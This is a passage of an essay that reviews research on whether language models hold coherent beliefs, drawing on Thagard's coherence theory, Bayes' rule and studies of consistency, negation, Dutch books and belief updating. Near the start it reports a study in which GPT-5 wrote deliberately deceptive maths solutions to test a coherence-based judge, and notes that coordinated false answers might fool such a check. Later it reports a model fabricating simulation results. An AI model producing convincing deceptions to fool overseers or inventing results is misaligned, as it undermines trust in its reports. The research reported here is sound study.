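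Coherent answers may still tend to be true, even though these proofs show that coherence can't guarantee truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, greater coherence went with a higher probability of truth in most cases, for almost all the measures philosophers have proposed. Qiu and colleagues found something similar in a preliminary experiment with language models. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, acted as the judge. It assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions did better when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became in light of one another. This score is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of mutual support. Like the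 surplus over the independent-error baseline, it subtracts what the answers would achieve separately. A deceiver that made its false solutions agree with one another might still pass.

Thagard has replies to most of these objections. Critics complained that coherence is circular, because it justifies one belief by a second and the second by the first. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that their algorithms don't move from one belief to the next, and that the connectionist network evaluates all of them at once. Thagard also rejects probability as the framework for coherence, and the philosopher Ted Poston has argued that the proof against BonJour depends on that framework and doesn't carry over to explanatory coherence. Poston's argument seems right, since W isn't calculated from probabilities. But W has a similar problem, because without the bonuses a set of beliefs and its exact opposite get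 the same score.

His main reply is therefore data priority. Thagard and Verbeurgt agree that truth is correspondence to a world outside the mind, and they argue that observation and experiment involve causal contact with that world. Hypotheses that fit a large body of observations are then connected to it too. Thagard later added that the explanations should describe causal mechanisms. We have more reason to believe that faulty wiring caused a fire if we can say how worn insulation let a current jump between two wires and ignite the dust around them, because each step gives an investigator something else to check.

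Any such contact is mostly second-hand for a language model. Its training text includes reports by people who did open burned fuse boxes, along with novels, rumours and copied mistakes. Anyone using coherence as evidence that the model's answers are true has to show that enough of those reports are credible and independent. Showing that the model has a belief system requires less, because a belief system can include false beliefs, as a conspiracy theorist's does.

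## Results from linked questions of fact

The Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad, a short line in Maine, started in the city of Belfast. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a language model in which city in Waldo County the line began. It answered Belfast every time, and described Belfast as a city in Waldo County. But when they asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. It also changed its original answer to Burnham Junction when the prompt stated that "verified records" place Burnham Junction in Waldo County.

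Xu and colleagues suspected that a model is easier to talk out of a correct answer if it gets related facts wrong. They tested this on 2,000 facts that don't change over time, 500 each from natural science, arts and culture, social science and sport.

### Facts and their neighbours

Each fact has an average of 7.84 neighbour questions, all about the correct answer to the main question. Some ask about its attributes (is Belfast on the coast of Maine?), some ask about logical consequences, and others ask for a choice between the correct answer and similar candidates. A language model wrote the questions and other models checked them. Xu and colleagues kept a question if at least two of three human experts approved it.

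They asked each question in a separate prompt and combined the results into a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, or NCB:

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of 30 runs in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m neighbour questions, over 10 runs each. The second factor is a geometric mean, so low values reduce it more than they would reduce an ordinary average.

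Suppose a model always gets the main question right, and that question has eight neighbour questions. The model answers six of them correctly in all 10 runs, another in 5 runs, and the last in 2. The product of these rates is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the NCB is the eighth root of 0.1, which is 0.75. The ordinary average would be 0.84. If the model got one neighbour question wrong in every run, its NCB would be 0, however well it did on the others.

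### Correct answers under pressure

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then added to the prompt invented answers attributed to other AI agents, all giving the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so a model can easily be led to abandon an answer it had given every time. The drop was smaller in the main experiments, where the same model's accuracy was still about 60% with wrong answers from as many as ten agents, even in the more vulnerable of two groups of facts.

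The main experiments used four models and, for each, only the facts it had answered correctly in all 30 runs. Xu and colleagues ranked these facts by NCB and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%, which gave groups of 161 to 250 facts. They applied two kinds of pressure:

- **Peers.** Other agents give the wrong answer, or discuss true facts about the wrong candidate. If the right answer is Newton, for example, they might talk about Leibniz.
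- **Sources.** A text attributed to a friend, a blog or an academic paper makes false claims in favour of the wrong candidate, or gives true but irrelevant facts about it.

The table shows by what percentage accuracy fell.

| Model | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
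| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

In every case, accuracy fell between half and two-thirds as much on high-NCB facts as on low-NCB facts. The difference remained when Xu and colleagues added more peers. As the number of agents giving Qwen3-30B the wrong answer rose to ten, its accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on low-NCB facts and from 90% to 80% on high-NCB facts. A single agent with the right answer among five with the wrong one helped noticeably, as a lone dissenter did in Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in people.

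Having the model reason before it answered often increased the loss. For Qwen2.5, the loss on low-NCB facts under pressure from peers rose from 25.7% to 31.6%. For Qwen3-30B, the loss on high-NCB facts under pressure from sources rose from 14.6% to 33.9%. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the loss. On low-NCB facts under pressure from peers, it cut the loss to 16.0% for Qwen3-30B and 15.4% for the Thinking version. Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with a second turn when the pressure came from sources, although Xu and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent.

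The gap between the two groups of facts did not close in larger models, and it showed no clear trend across versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### Connected facts or famous ones

We would expect these results if neighbouring facts kept an answer stable, as positive constraints do in Thagard's theory. But the subjects' fame could also explain them. Training text repeats facts about famous subjects more often, so a model may hold each fact firmly even if none depends on the others.

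Xu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate their facts from 1 to 10 for popularity and difficulty. The median popularity was about 7 for high-NCB facts and about 4 for low-NCB facts, and the high-NCB facts were also rated easier. They did not compare high- and low-NCB facts of equal popularity, so popularity could explain some or all of the difference. A perfect record over 30 runs also does not guarantee that the model was equally sure of all the facts, because a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time will still get 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

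NCB also differs from Thagard's measure of coherence because it counts correct answers. If a model wrongly gives a composer's birthplace as Vienna instead of Prague, and consistently describes the composer's childhood as Viennese, its answers fit together but the NCB is 0. The stress tests leave out such cases because they use only facts the model always gets right.

For the same reason, the independent-error baseline can't detect mutual constraint in these groups. If the model always gets the main fact right, the share of links it satisfies equals its accuracy on the neighbours, whether or not the answers depend on each other. A better test would include facts that the model often gets wrong and check whether it does worse on their neighbours than on the neighbours of equally popular facts that it gets right. Such a test could use Xu and colleagues' full set of 2,000 facts.

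Dies and colleagues compared propositions that a model found about equally probable but that differed in stability, meaning how often a belief survives when the model takes another proposition as given. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, to estimate the probability it assigns to a proposition, both on its own and given other propositions. A simulated user then challenged the model's answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of 12 models and three subjects, the less stable beliefs moved more on average.

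This is better evidence that relations between beliefs matter, but the effect was small. The typical difference was between one and three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. The same propositions also tended to be fragile across different models. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could come from the propositions or the method of measurement rather than from connections inside each model.

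### Training a model to hold its answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new beliefs more robust. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had got wrong, using three methods. One used paraphrases of the question and answer, and another used questions with supporting evidence. The third, which they call Structure-Aware Training, starts with two copies of the model trained on paraphrases. The teacher copy stays fixed and is given only the question. The student copy is given the same question after either a passage about related facts or some unrelated web text. Training pushes the student's answer probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the extra text stops affecting the answer.

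| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Average accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Despite its name, the method rewards the model for giving the same answer whatever comes before the question, not for connecting the answer to other facts. It would work just as well on a false answer, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect errors from correction. In Thagard's theory, a belief should survive irrelevant talk about Leibniz but change in response to strong enough evidence, and the method trains only the first of these behaviors.

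### Negation and implication

Fame is less of a problem when the linked questions share a subject, as a statement and its negation do. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 yes/no questions with four rewordings each. Some rewordings add one "not", which reverses the right answer, or two, which should leave it unchanged. Others use the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A change from active to passive voice serves as a control.

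GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Moderate error rates add up quickly over five questions, so the lower score need not mean that the model constantly contradicts itself. Its success rates on the four most common rewordings were 72.4% (contrapositive), 84.6% (double negation), 94.6% (single negation) and 98.7% (passive voice). Multiplying these rates gives 57%, so independent errors would produce nearly the same result. The same rough calculation gives 85% for GPT-5.4, which scored 86.6%, and 95% for o4-mini, which scored 96.9%.

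GPT-5.4-mini's errors seem to depend mostly on a question's wording, which suggests that it misreads certain constructions, not that it holds conflicting beliefs. If it doubted that cats are mammals, it should get several versions of that question wrong. Many of the questions also state their own premises, so they test reasoning more than stored knowledge. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's score stayed the same because it improved on other questions but did worse on those about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

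A more revealing test is to negate a question that a model can already answer. Anyone who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain can name a city that isn't. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" to eight models that had answered the ordinary version correctly. Depending on the model, 37–71% of the answers repeated the original one. These averages include logic puzzles and, for most of the models, questions about pictures. On PopQA, a collection of factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer about 45% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 34%.

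Some of these repetitions may be charitable readings of an odd question, since the user may well have typed it by mistake. But Yoon and colleagues also examined the internals of four open models in cases where the models did change their answer. They found that "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a stock alternative such as "Paris", so the models don't seem to recall Madrid first and then exclude it. The open models also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. If the belief about Madrid constrained the answer to the negated question, more confident models should repeat "Madrid" less often.

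The evidence on implication is harder to interpret. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested models that had gone through pre-training only. One of their rules is that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal. They adjusted the token probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" to estimate how acceptable the model finds each as a continuation. The probability that the rule holds is then

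1 − P(dog) × (1 − P(mammal))

When both probabilities are 0.5, this gives 0.75, so they counted the model as consistent only above 0.75. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, was consistent on 79.7% of such rules, and the version with 12 billion parameters on only 45.2%. Llama and Qwen models showed the same trend.

Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Take the rule that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. A model that gives "dog" and "mammal" a probability of 0.1 each scores 0.91, because the rule holds whenever its "if" part is false. A model that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 is more accurate about golden retrievers but scores 0.64. People also rarely write that a golden retriever is a mammal, so a model may give "mammal" a lower probability because it is better at predicting text, not because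 it is less confident that the statement is true.

Reversing a relation can also show where a model fails to connect facts. If Anna is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Anna. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large database of statements generated by GPT-4.1. The database often records a marriage in one direction only. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing entries, it named the right person 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up a name the rest of the time. The model had already failed to supply these entries once, so 9% is not its success rate on marriages in general. Still, a person who believed that Anna is married to Ben would not need a separate memory to say who Ben is married to.

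Models can also fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. To name the capital of the country where Chopin was born, a model has to get from Chopin to Poland and from Poland to Warsaw. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models fail such questions even though they answer the question for each step correctly. In some cases the model retrieves the intermediate fact internally, but its later layers don't use it. Written reasoning can help because the model can write "Poland" and continue from there.

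### A secret choice in twenty questions

A model can give answers that fit together within one conversation without having settled on anything. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. The model sees ten numbered options, is asked to secretly choose one, and answers yes/no questions from another model that tries to guess it. The options were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version and things such as animals in the other.

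Luo and colleagues tracked the model's secret choice by copying the conversation after every turn and asking in the copy which option the model had chosen. The main game continued without this question, so the model never saw its earlier replies. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the reply changed.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
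| GPT-4o | 43 | not tested | 23 | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 29 | 11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 54 | 38 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 71 | 12 | 33 |

The model's secret changed at least once in almost every game. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the games shared their opening turns, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But GPT-4o's results show why consistent answers are weak evidence of a fixed choice. Its secret changed in every game, but a second model that checked its yes/no answers found no contradictions. After a few questions, several options often still fit all the answers, so a model can switch between them without contradicting itself.

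Conversely, a model can name the same secret fairly steadily without using it to answer the questions. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its reply about the secret close to its first reply. After this training, the reply changed on 14% of turns in the number game, down from 37%, but every game still contained a contradiction in the yes/no answers.

The drift probably has more to do with memory than with belief. Chat software usually discards a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, so the model can't keep a secret number in mind as a person can. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the model chooses a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers asked for the word in one copy of the conversation. In other copies, they asked about five candidate words that fitted the clues, including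 the one the model had named. Given only the visible conversation, four open models confirmed their own word and rejected the others in 2–12% of games. When the software kept the hidden reasoning, this rose to 82–98%. A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well for most of the models.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model without private memory can't play such games reliably. If two secrets fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next question, the model can't determine which one it chose. The proof assumes that the choice can vary between games. A model that always picked the same secret after the same opening could work it out again each turn. Facts learned in training are more like this second case, because the parameters stay the same throughout the conversation and the model can retrieve a fact from them again. A model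 that keeps changing its secret may therefore still have a stable belief about the capital of Spain.

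## Degrees of belief and new evidence

Someone who blames faulty wiring for a fire should think again after learning that there was petrol on the floor. Extending the fire example shows when Thagard's theory requires a change of mind. So far, blaming the wiring scored 9 out of 10 and blaming an arsonist scored 8. Now add two observations:

- e5: There was petrol on the floor.
- e6: A neighbour saw someone climb out of a window just before the fire.

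Only arson explains either of them. As before, each of these links has a weight of 1, and accepting an observation adds a bonus of 2.

| Evidence | Available weight | Wiring | Arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse box and burned house | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Petrol added | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Petrol and the person at the window added | 16 | 13 | 14 |

Someone who blames the wiring can accept that there was petrol, and get the bonus for accepting it, but cannot explain it. The petrol alone produces a tie between arson and faulty wiring. With both observations, arson wins and the belief in faulty wiring must be rejected, even though nobody has inspected the wiring and found it sound. Accepting arson leaves the fuse box unexplained.

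The greedy algorithm, which makes one change at a time, would go on blaming the wiring rather than reach the new division, because neither change raises the score by itself. Accepting arson while still blaming the wiring leaves the score at 13, and rejecting the wiring without accepting arson lowers it to 8. Thagard's connectionist network does switch. When it runs with the same settings as before, starting from the values at which it had settled, arson rises from −0.62 to 0.79 and the wiring falls from 0.77 to −0.52. Like the greedy algorithm, a language model could have all the right links between its beliefs and still fail to revise them.

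### Coherence and Bayes' rule

Most researchers who study how language models respond to evidence compare them with Bayes' rule instead of Thagard's theory. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if arson) / P(evidence if wiring)

Suppose faulty wiring is at first four times as probable as arson, so that arson has a probability of 20%. If petrol on the floor is ten times as likely after arson as after a wiring fault, the odds become 10 to 4 in favour of arson, a probability of 71%. If the sighting at the window is also five times as likely after arson as after a wiring fault, the odds rise to 50 to 4, a probability of 93%.

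Both methods lead to the conclusion that the fire was arson, but they require different information. Bayes' rule requires the probability of finding petrol under each hypothesis. In a garage, petrol might be only twice as likely if the fire was arson, which would raise the probability of arson from 20% to 33%. Thagard's theory requires only information about what explains what. An innocent explanation for the petrol, such as a lawnmower in the corner, is added as a hypothesis that competes with arson. The theory also allows an observation to be rejected if it fits badly with everything else, whereas Bayes' rule in its simplest form treats the evidence as certain.

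Thagard places the two methods in separate traditions. The explanationist tradition goes back at least to Aristotle, who inferred that the planets are near because this would explain why they don't twinkle. The probabilist tradition began with seventeenth-century mathematics. Thagard concluded that his program ECHO can serve as an "intuitively appealing and computationally efficient approximation" to reasoning with probabilities, but he did not think this settled the dispute between the traditions. One difference is that ECHO directly links two hypotheses that together explain something, and a probabilistic network doesn't.

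If coherence only approximates Bayesian reasoning, a model can pass Thagard's test and fail the Bayesian one. It might reject the wiring as the cause of the fire once the evidence turns against that explanation, but still give arson a probability of 60% when the evidence supports 93%. The experiments below mostly measure such probabilities, so a model that fails them could still have a belief system in Thagard's sense.

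### Bets that lose whatever happens

Bayes' rule applies only to degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for this with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose that exactly one of two events will occur, and someone gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. They would value a ticket that pays $1 if the first event occurs at 60 cents, and the same kind of ticket on the second at 50 cents. If they buy both, they pay $1.10 and get back $1. A Dutch book exists if and only if someone's probabilities break the axioms.

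Filbry and colleagues took forecasting questions from ForecastBench and wrote logically related versions of them. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each. The table shows an example of Gemini 2.5 Pro violating each rule. The model answered every question in a new conversation.

| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
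| A stronger claim is no more probable than a weaker one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When each question had its own conversation, more than half the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4 31B. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved markedly.

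So the stronger models can apply the rules to numbers they can see. Filbry and colleagues infer that the contradictions between conversations arise because the model lacks a persistent common representation, meaning a stored degree of belief about the election that both answers draw on. If they are right, this counts against the model having a belief system, since beliefs that exist only within a conversation can't constrain one another across conversations.

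### Noise, wording or no common belief

Noise could also produce many of these violations. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness and counted even tiny deviations as violations. Suppose a model has perfectly coherent degrees of belief, but states each one correctly only half the time and is otherwise 5 percentage points too high or too low, equally often. The probabilities it states for an event and its opposite will fail to add up to 100% in 62.5% of cases. Within one conversation, a model that has written 50% for a Democrat can make the two answers add up by subtracting the first from 100, whatever it believes about the election.

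Chance will affect a model's probability judgments most when the event is uncertain. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models to judge the same event repeatedly. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was close to 0 or 1.

The scoring also treats some pairs of questions as exact opposites or equivalents when they aren't. One scenario treats Elon Musk's removal as head of Tesla as the opposite of his still being in the post, but he could also resign. Another treats courts "blocking" a restriction on postal ballots as the same event as "striking down" the restriction, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down could therefore be coherent.

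But noise can't easily explain a gap as large as the 20 points in the Donbas example, and one study measured the noise directly. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, such as a pair of sentences or a medical research question with its context. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. In separate requests, they asked whether a particular label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add to 1.

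Jev's probabilities were off by 0.064 on average. Jev gave slightly different answers to identical requests, but this noise alone would have produced an error of only 0.013, and averaging two answers to each question barely changed the result. Most of the error came from Jev's general tendency to accept simple statements about a label. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, although only one label could apply. The errors were largest where Jev was unsure.

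Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" and "no" had an average error of 0.293, far more than variation between repeated requests could explain. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model answered no to both a statement and its negation. When Li and colleagues asked it to write down its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122 and the bias reversed, so that it more often accepted both than rejected both. The same model can therefore seem too sceptical or too credulous depending on how a tester measures its probabilities, and neither bias necessarily reflects an underlying belief.

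These results suggest that the form of a question shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues found that switching between two wordings of "one of the other labels applies" changed Jev's probability by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation. Such shifts could produce Dutch books even if all the answers came from a single degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted a model's decisions from one hidden number per case, which also counts against the idea that the model forms each answer from scratch, though their prompts included all the evidence.

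Asking everything in one request made no difference to Jev, whereas Filbry and colleagues saw a large improvement. But Jev's design is secret, and it may process each question in a request without using its answers to the others.

The Dutch book test would be better if it averaged answers over several wordings and many fresh conversations. If the averages still contradict each other, the model probably has no common degree of belief behind them. Nobody seems to have done this with facts a model learned in training. Until someone does, the figure of more than half is best taken as an upper limit on how often a model's underlying beliefs conflict.

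### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models update correctly within a conversation. In a version of twenty questions, the model tries to identify an animal by keeping a list of candidates, asking a yes/no question, and then judging how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. The researchers also had the model judge each animal on each question separately, for example how probable it is that a macaw swims. They combined these separate judgments by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's overall judgment. The comparison tests whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

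The other task, ProteinWorld, has a fixed right answer. The prompt describes invented proteins, which the model can't have read about in training, along with the measurements each tends to produce and the starting probabilities. The model receives the results of up to six experiments and gives a probability for each protein.

Without written reasoning, all five models' probabilities moved far from those given by Bayes' rule after a few experiments in both tasks. By the end, the models gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that followed the rule. The stronger models often ranked the possibilities correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. In one case with four proteins, a measurement left only two possible, with correct probabilities of 97% and 3%. Gemma 4 31B gave them 64% and 36%.

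With reasoning switched on, the model got exactly 97% and 3%. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to Bayes' rule in the simple version of ProteinWorld, except when they made arithmetic errors or ran out of space for reasoning. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to simulate. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded from two experiments in one case.

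| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation, but then made up the results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it used a rough argument that eliminated two proteins whose combined probability was 42%. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about a percentage point of the right answer for every protein.

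This kind of revision is impressive, but it wouldn't reveal a belief system. The prompt supplies the starting probabilities and the meaning of every measurement, so the model can calculate the answer without changing any belief of its own, just as an accountant can work out the consequences of figures without believing them. Twenty questions comes closer to revealing one, because the model has to use what it knows about animals. But a model that had memorised every fact about macaws separately would also be consistent, as the almanac is.

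### When following Bayes' rule makes answers worse

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, similarly checked models against their own answers. They asked a model how probable it found each of four hypotheses and how probable the evidence would be under each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the conclusion the model should reach, given its own answers. They measured the distance between that result and the model's stated conclusion, which they called the information processing gap.

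The idea goes back to the statistician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated Bayes' rule as a way of turning input information into output information. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that his comparison of input and output depends on which measure of information is used. A large gap therefore means that a model departs from Bayes' rule by that measure, not that it has lost an absolute quantity of information.

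Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models take in evidence. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task than an exact calculation from the model's own probabilities.

This can happen because Bayes' rule multiplies errors. Suppose each of ten clues should double the odds that arson, rather than the wiring, caused the fire, but a model's figures triple them. Together, the clues should multiply the odds by about 1,000, but the model's figures multiply them by about 59,000. A model that ignored its figures and moved more cautiously would break Bayes' rule but be closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly. For a test of belief, the result means that the probabilities a model states separately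 may not be the ones that guide its conclusions.

A model can also update well from an inaccurate starting estimate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models predicted the flips of a biased coin. Their errors came mainly from poor initial expectations, and they broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips.

Other results are less favourable. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' probabilities often became less accurate after they received extra information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models overreacted to new data when choosing experiments, and the earliest results replaced most of their earlier beliefs. Whether models cling to old beliefs or abandon them too fast seems to depend on the task.

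### Beliefs that move during a conversation

A degree of belief shouldn't change predictably without new evidence. If you are 60% sure of an answer and expect to be 80% sure after repeating it a few times, you should be 80% sure already. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

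Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the start but can't reach it immediately. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept for the plain version of the method. One model answered 78% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers relied on its long runs of repeated answers. So it was right when asked directly but wrong after repeating itself on at least 28% of the questions. The instructions for answering repeatedly, or the model's tendency to copy itself, may have created the belief instead of revealing it.

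When the researchers first collected five answers in separate runs and put them in the prompt, the drift shrank and accuracy returned to 78%. Those five answers give the model a rough summary of how sure it is. This supports the idea that seeing earlier answers steadies later ones, as it may have done in the Dutch book test. The result also shows that a belief can be stable within a conversation and still differ from the model's answer in a fresh one.

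Models can get worse at updating over longer conversations with real evidence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games that required inferring something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. In the simplest game, the prompt describes two types of opponent. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12.

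The researchers used probes to estimate the models' degrees of belief from their internal activations, and calculated how closely each change in belief matched the change Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, these internal beliefs matched much better than the probabilities the models stated. But their match fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and a word game. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later. The models may have given less weight to new evidence as the conversation grew, but part of the decline could also come from the probes, if they measure strong beliefs less accurately than weak ones.

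Even accurate beliefs had a limited influence on play. In about 95% of the simple games, the model would have earned more if it had chosen the best move against the opponent's strategy as estimated by the probe. When Sobotka and colleagues changed the models' activations to suggest a different strategy, the models' moves shifted towards the right response in about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance.

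### Training models to update

Training can improve both a model's beliefs and how it uses them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, stops, duration and departure time. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights the user prefers and should learn from each choice. One version had trained on the flights the user chose. Another had trained on the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule. These recommendations are sometimes wrong because the program doesn't know the user's preferences either.

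The second version, which had learned from the program, agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time. The first version agreed 69% of the time, and the original model about as often as chance. The first version probably did worse because it was trained on the user's real choices, which can depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so its training partly rewarded lucky guesses. The second version also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the second-best flight an average probability of 52% and the worst 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the first version.

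Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that this version had better internal estimates of the user's preferences. When they transferred those internal beliefs to the other version, its recommendations improved, though not to the same level. So the beliefs affected the answers, and the two versions also differed in how well they used them. These findings concern a belief about one user's taste in flights, formed within a single conversation.

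An older experiment dealt with a whole network of beliefs in a model's parameters. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that can only express the order of 200 items. Consistency requires, for example, that if item 3 comes before item 7 and item 7 before item 12, item 3 comes before item 12. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent even though the training texts were consistent.

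One possible reason is a paradox from voting. Suppose one text puts three items in the order A, B, C, another has B, C, A, and a third has C, A, B. Each order is consistent, but two of the three texts put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that followed the majority on each pair would end up with three beliefs that can't all be true. So if a model resolves conflicts in its training text separately for each fact, as it might with the capital of Canada, the resulting beliefs can contradict each other.

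Betz and Richardson then trained each model on texts it had written to express its current beliefs, and those beliefs gradually became more coherent. When the researchers introduced a new piece of evidence, further self-training spread its effects to related beliefs step by step, in rough agreement with Bayes' rule. Without self-training, the models could not keep their beliefs coherent as they learned. The process resembles Thagard's connectionist network, in which a change to one proposition reaches the others over many rounds.

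## Changing one belief and following its consequences

If a model's wrong answers about a composer's birthplace, teacher and language fit together, we can't tell from a coherence score whether it inferred some of them or memorised each one. To find out, a researcher can train the model on a different birthplace, without mentioning the teacher or the language, and then ask about all three in fresh conversations. If the model stores the answers separately, only the birthplace will change. If they constrain one another, the other two answers should change as well, or the model should fail to learn the new birthplace.

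We can use Thagard's coherence score to work out which of these to expect. Suppose training gives a new claim a bonus of 5, as if it were an observation, and the claim conflicts with several old beliefs. Each conflict is a negative constraint of weight 1. In one case, the claim conflicts with two old beliefs, each with other support worth only 0.5. In the other, it conflicts with ten, each with other support worth 2.

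| Division | Two weakly supported beliefs | Ten well-supported beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the new claim, reject the old beliefs | 7 | 15 |
| Accept the new claim, keep the old beliefs | 6 | 25 |
| Reject the new claim, keep the old beliefs | 3 | 30 |

A coherent system gives up the old beliefs in the first case and rejects the new claim in the second. In both cases, a model that stores its facts separately accepts the new claim and keeps every old belief that contradicts it, which is the outcome in the middle row.

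### Edits to single facts

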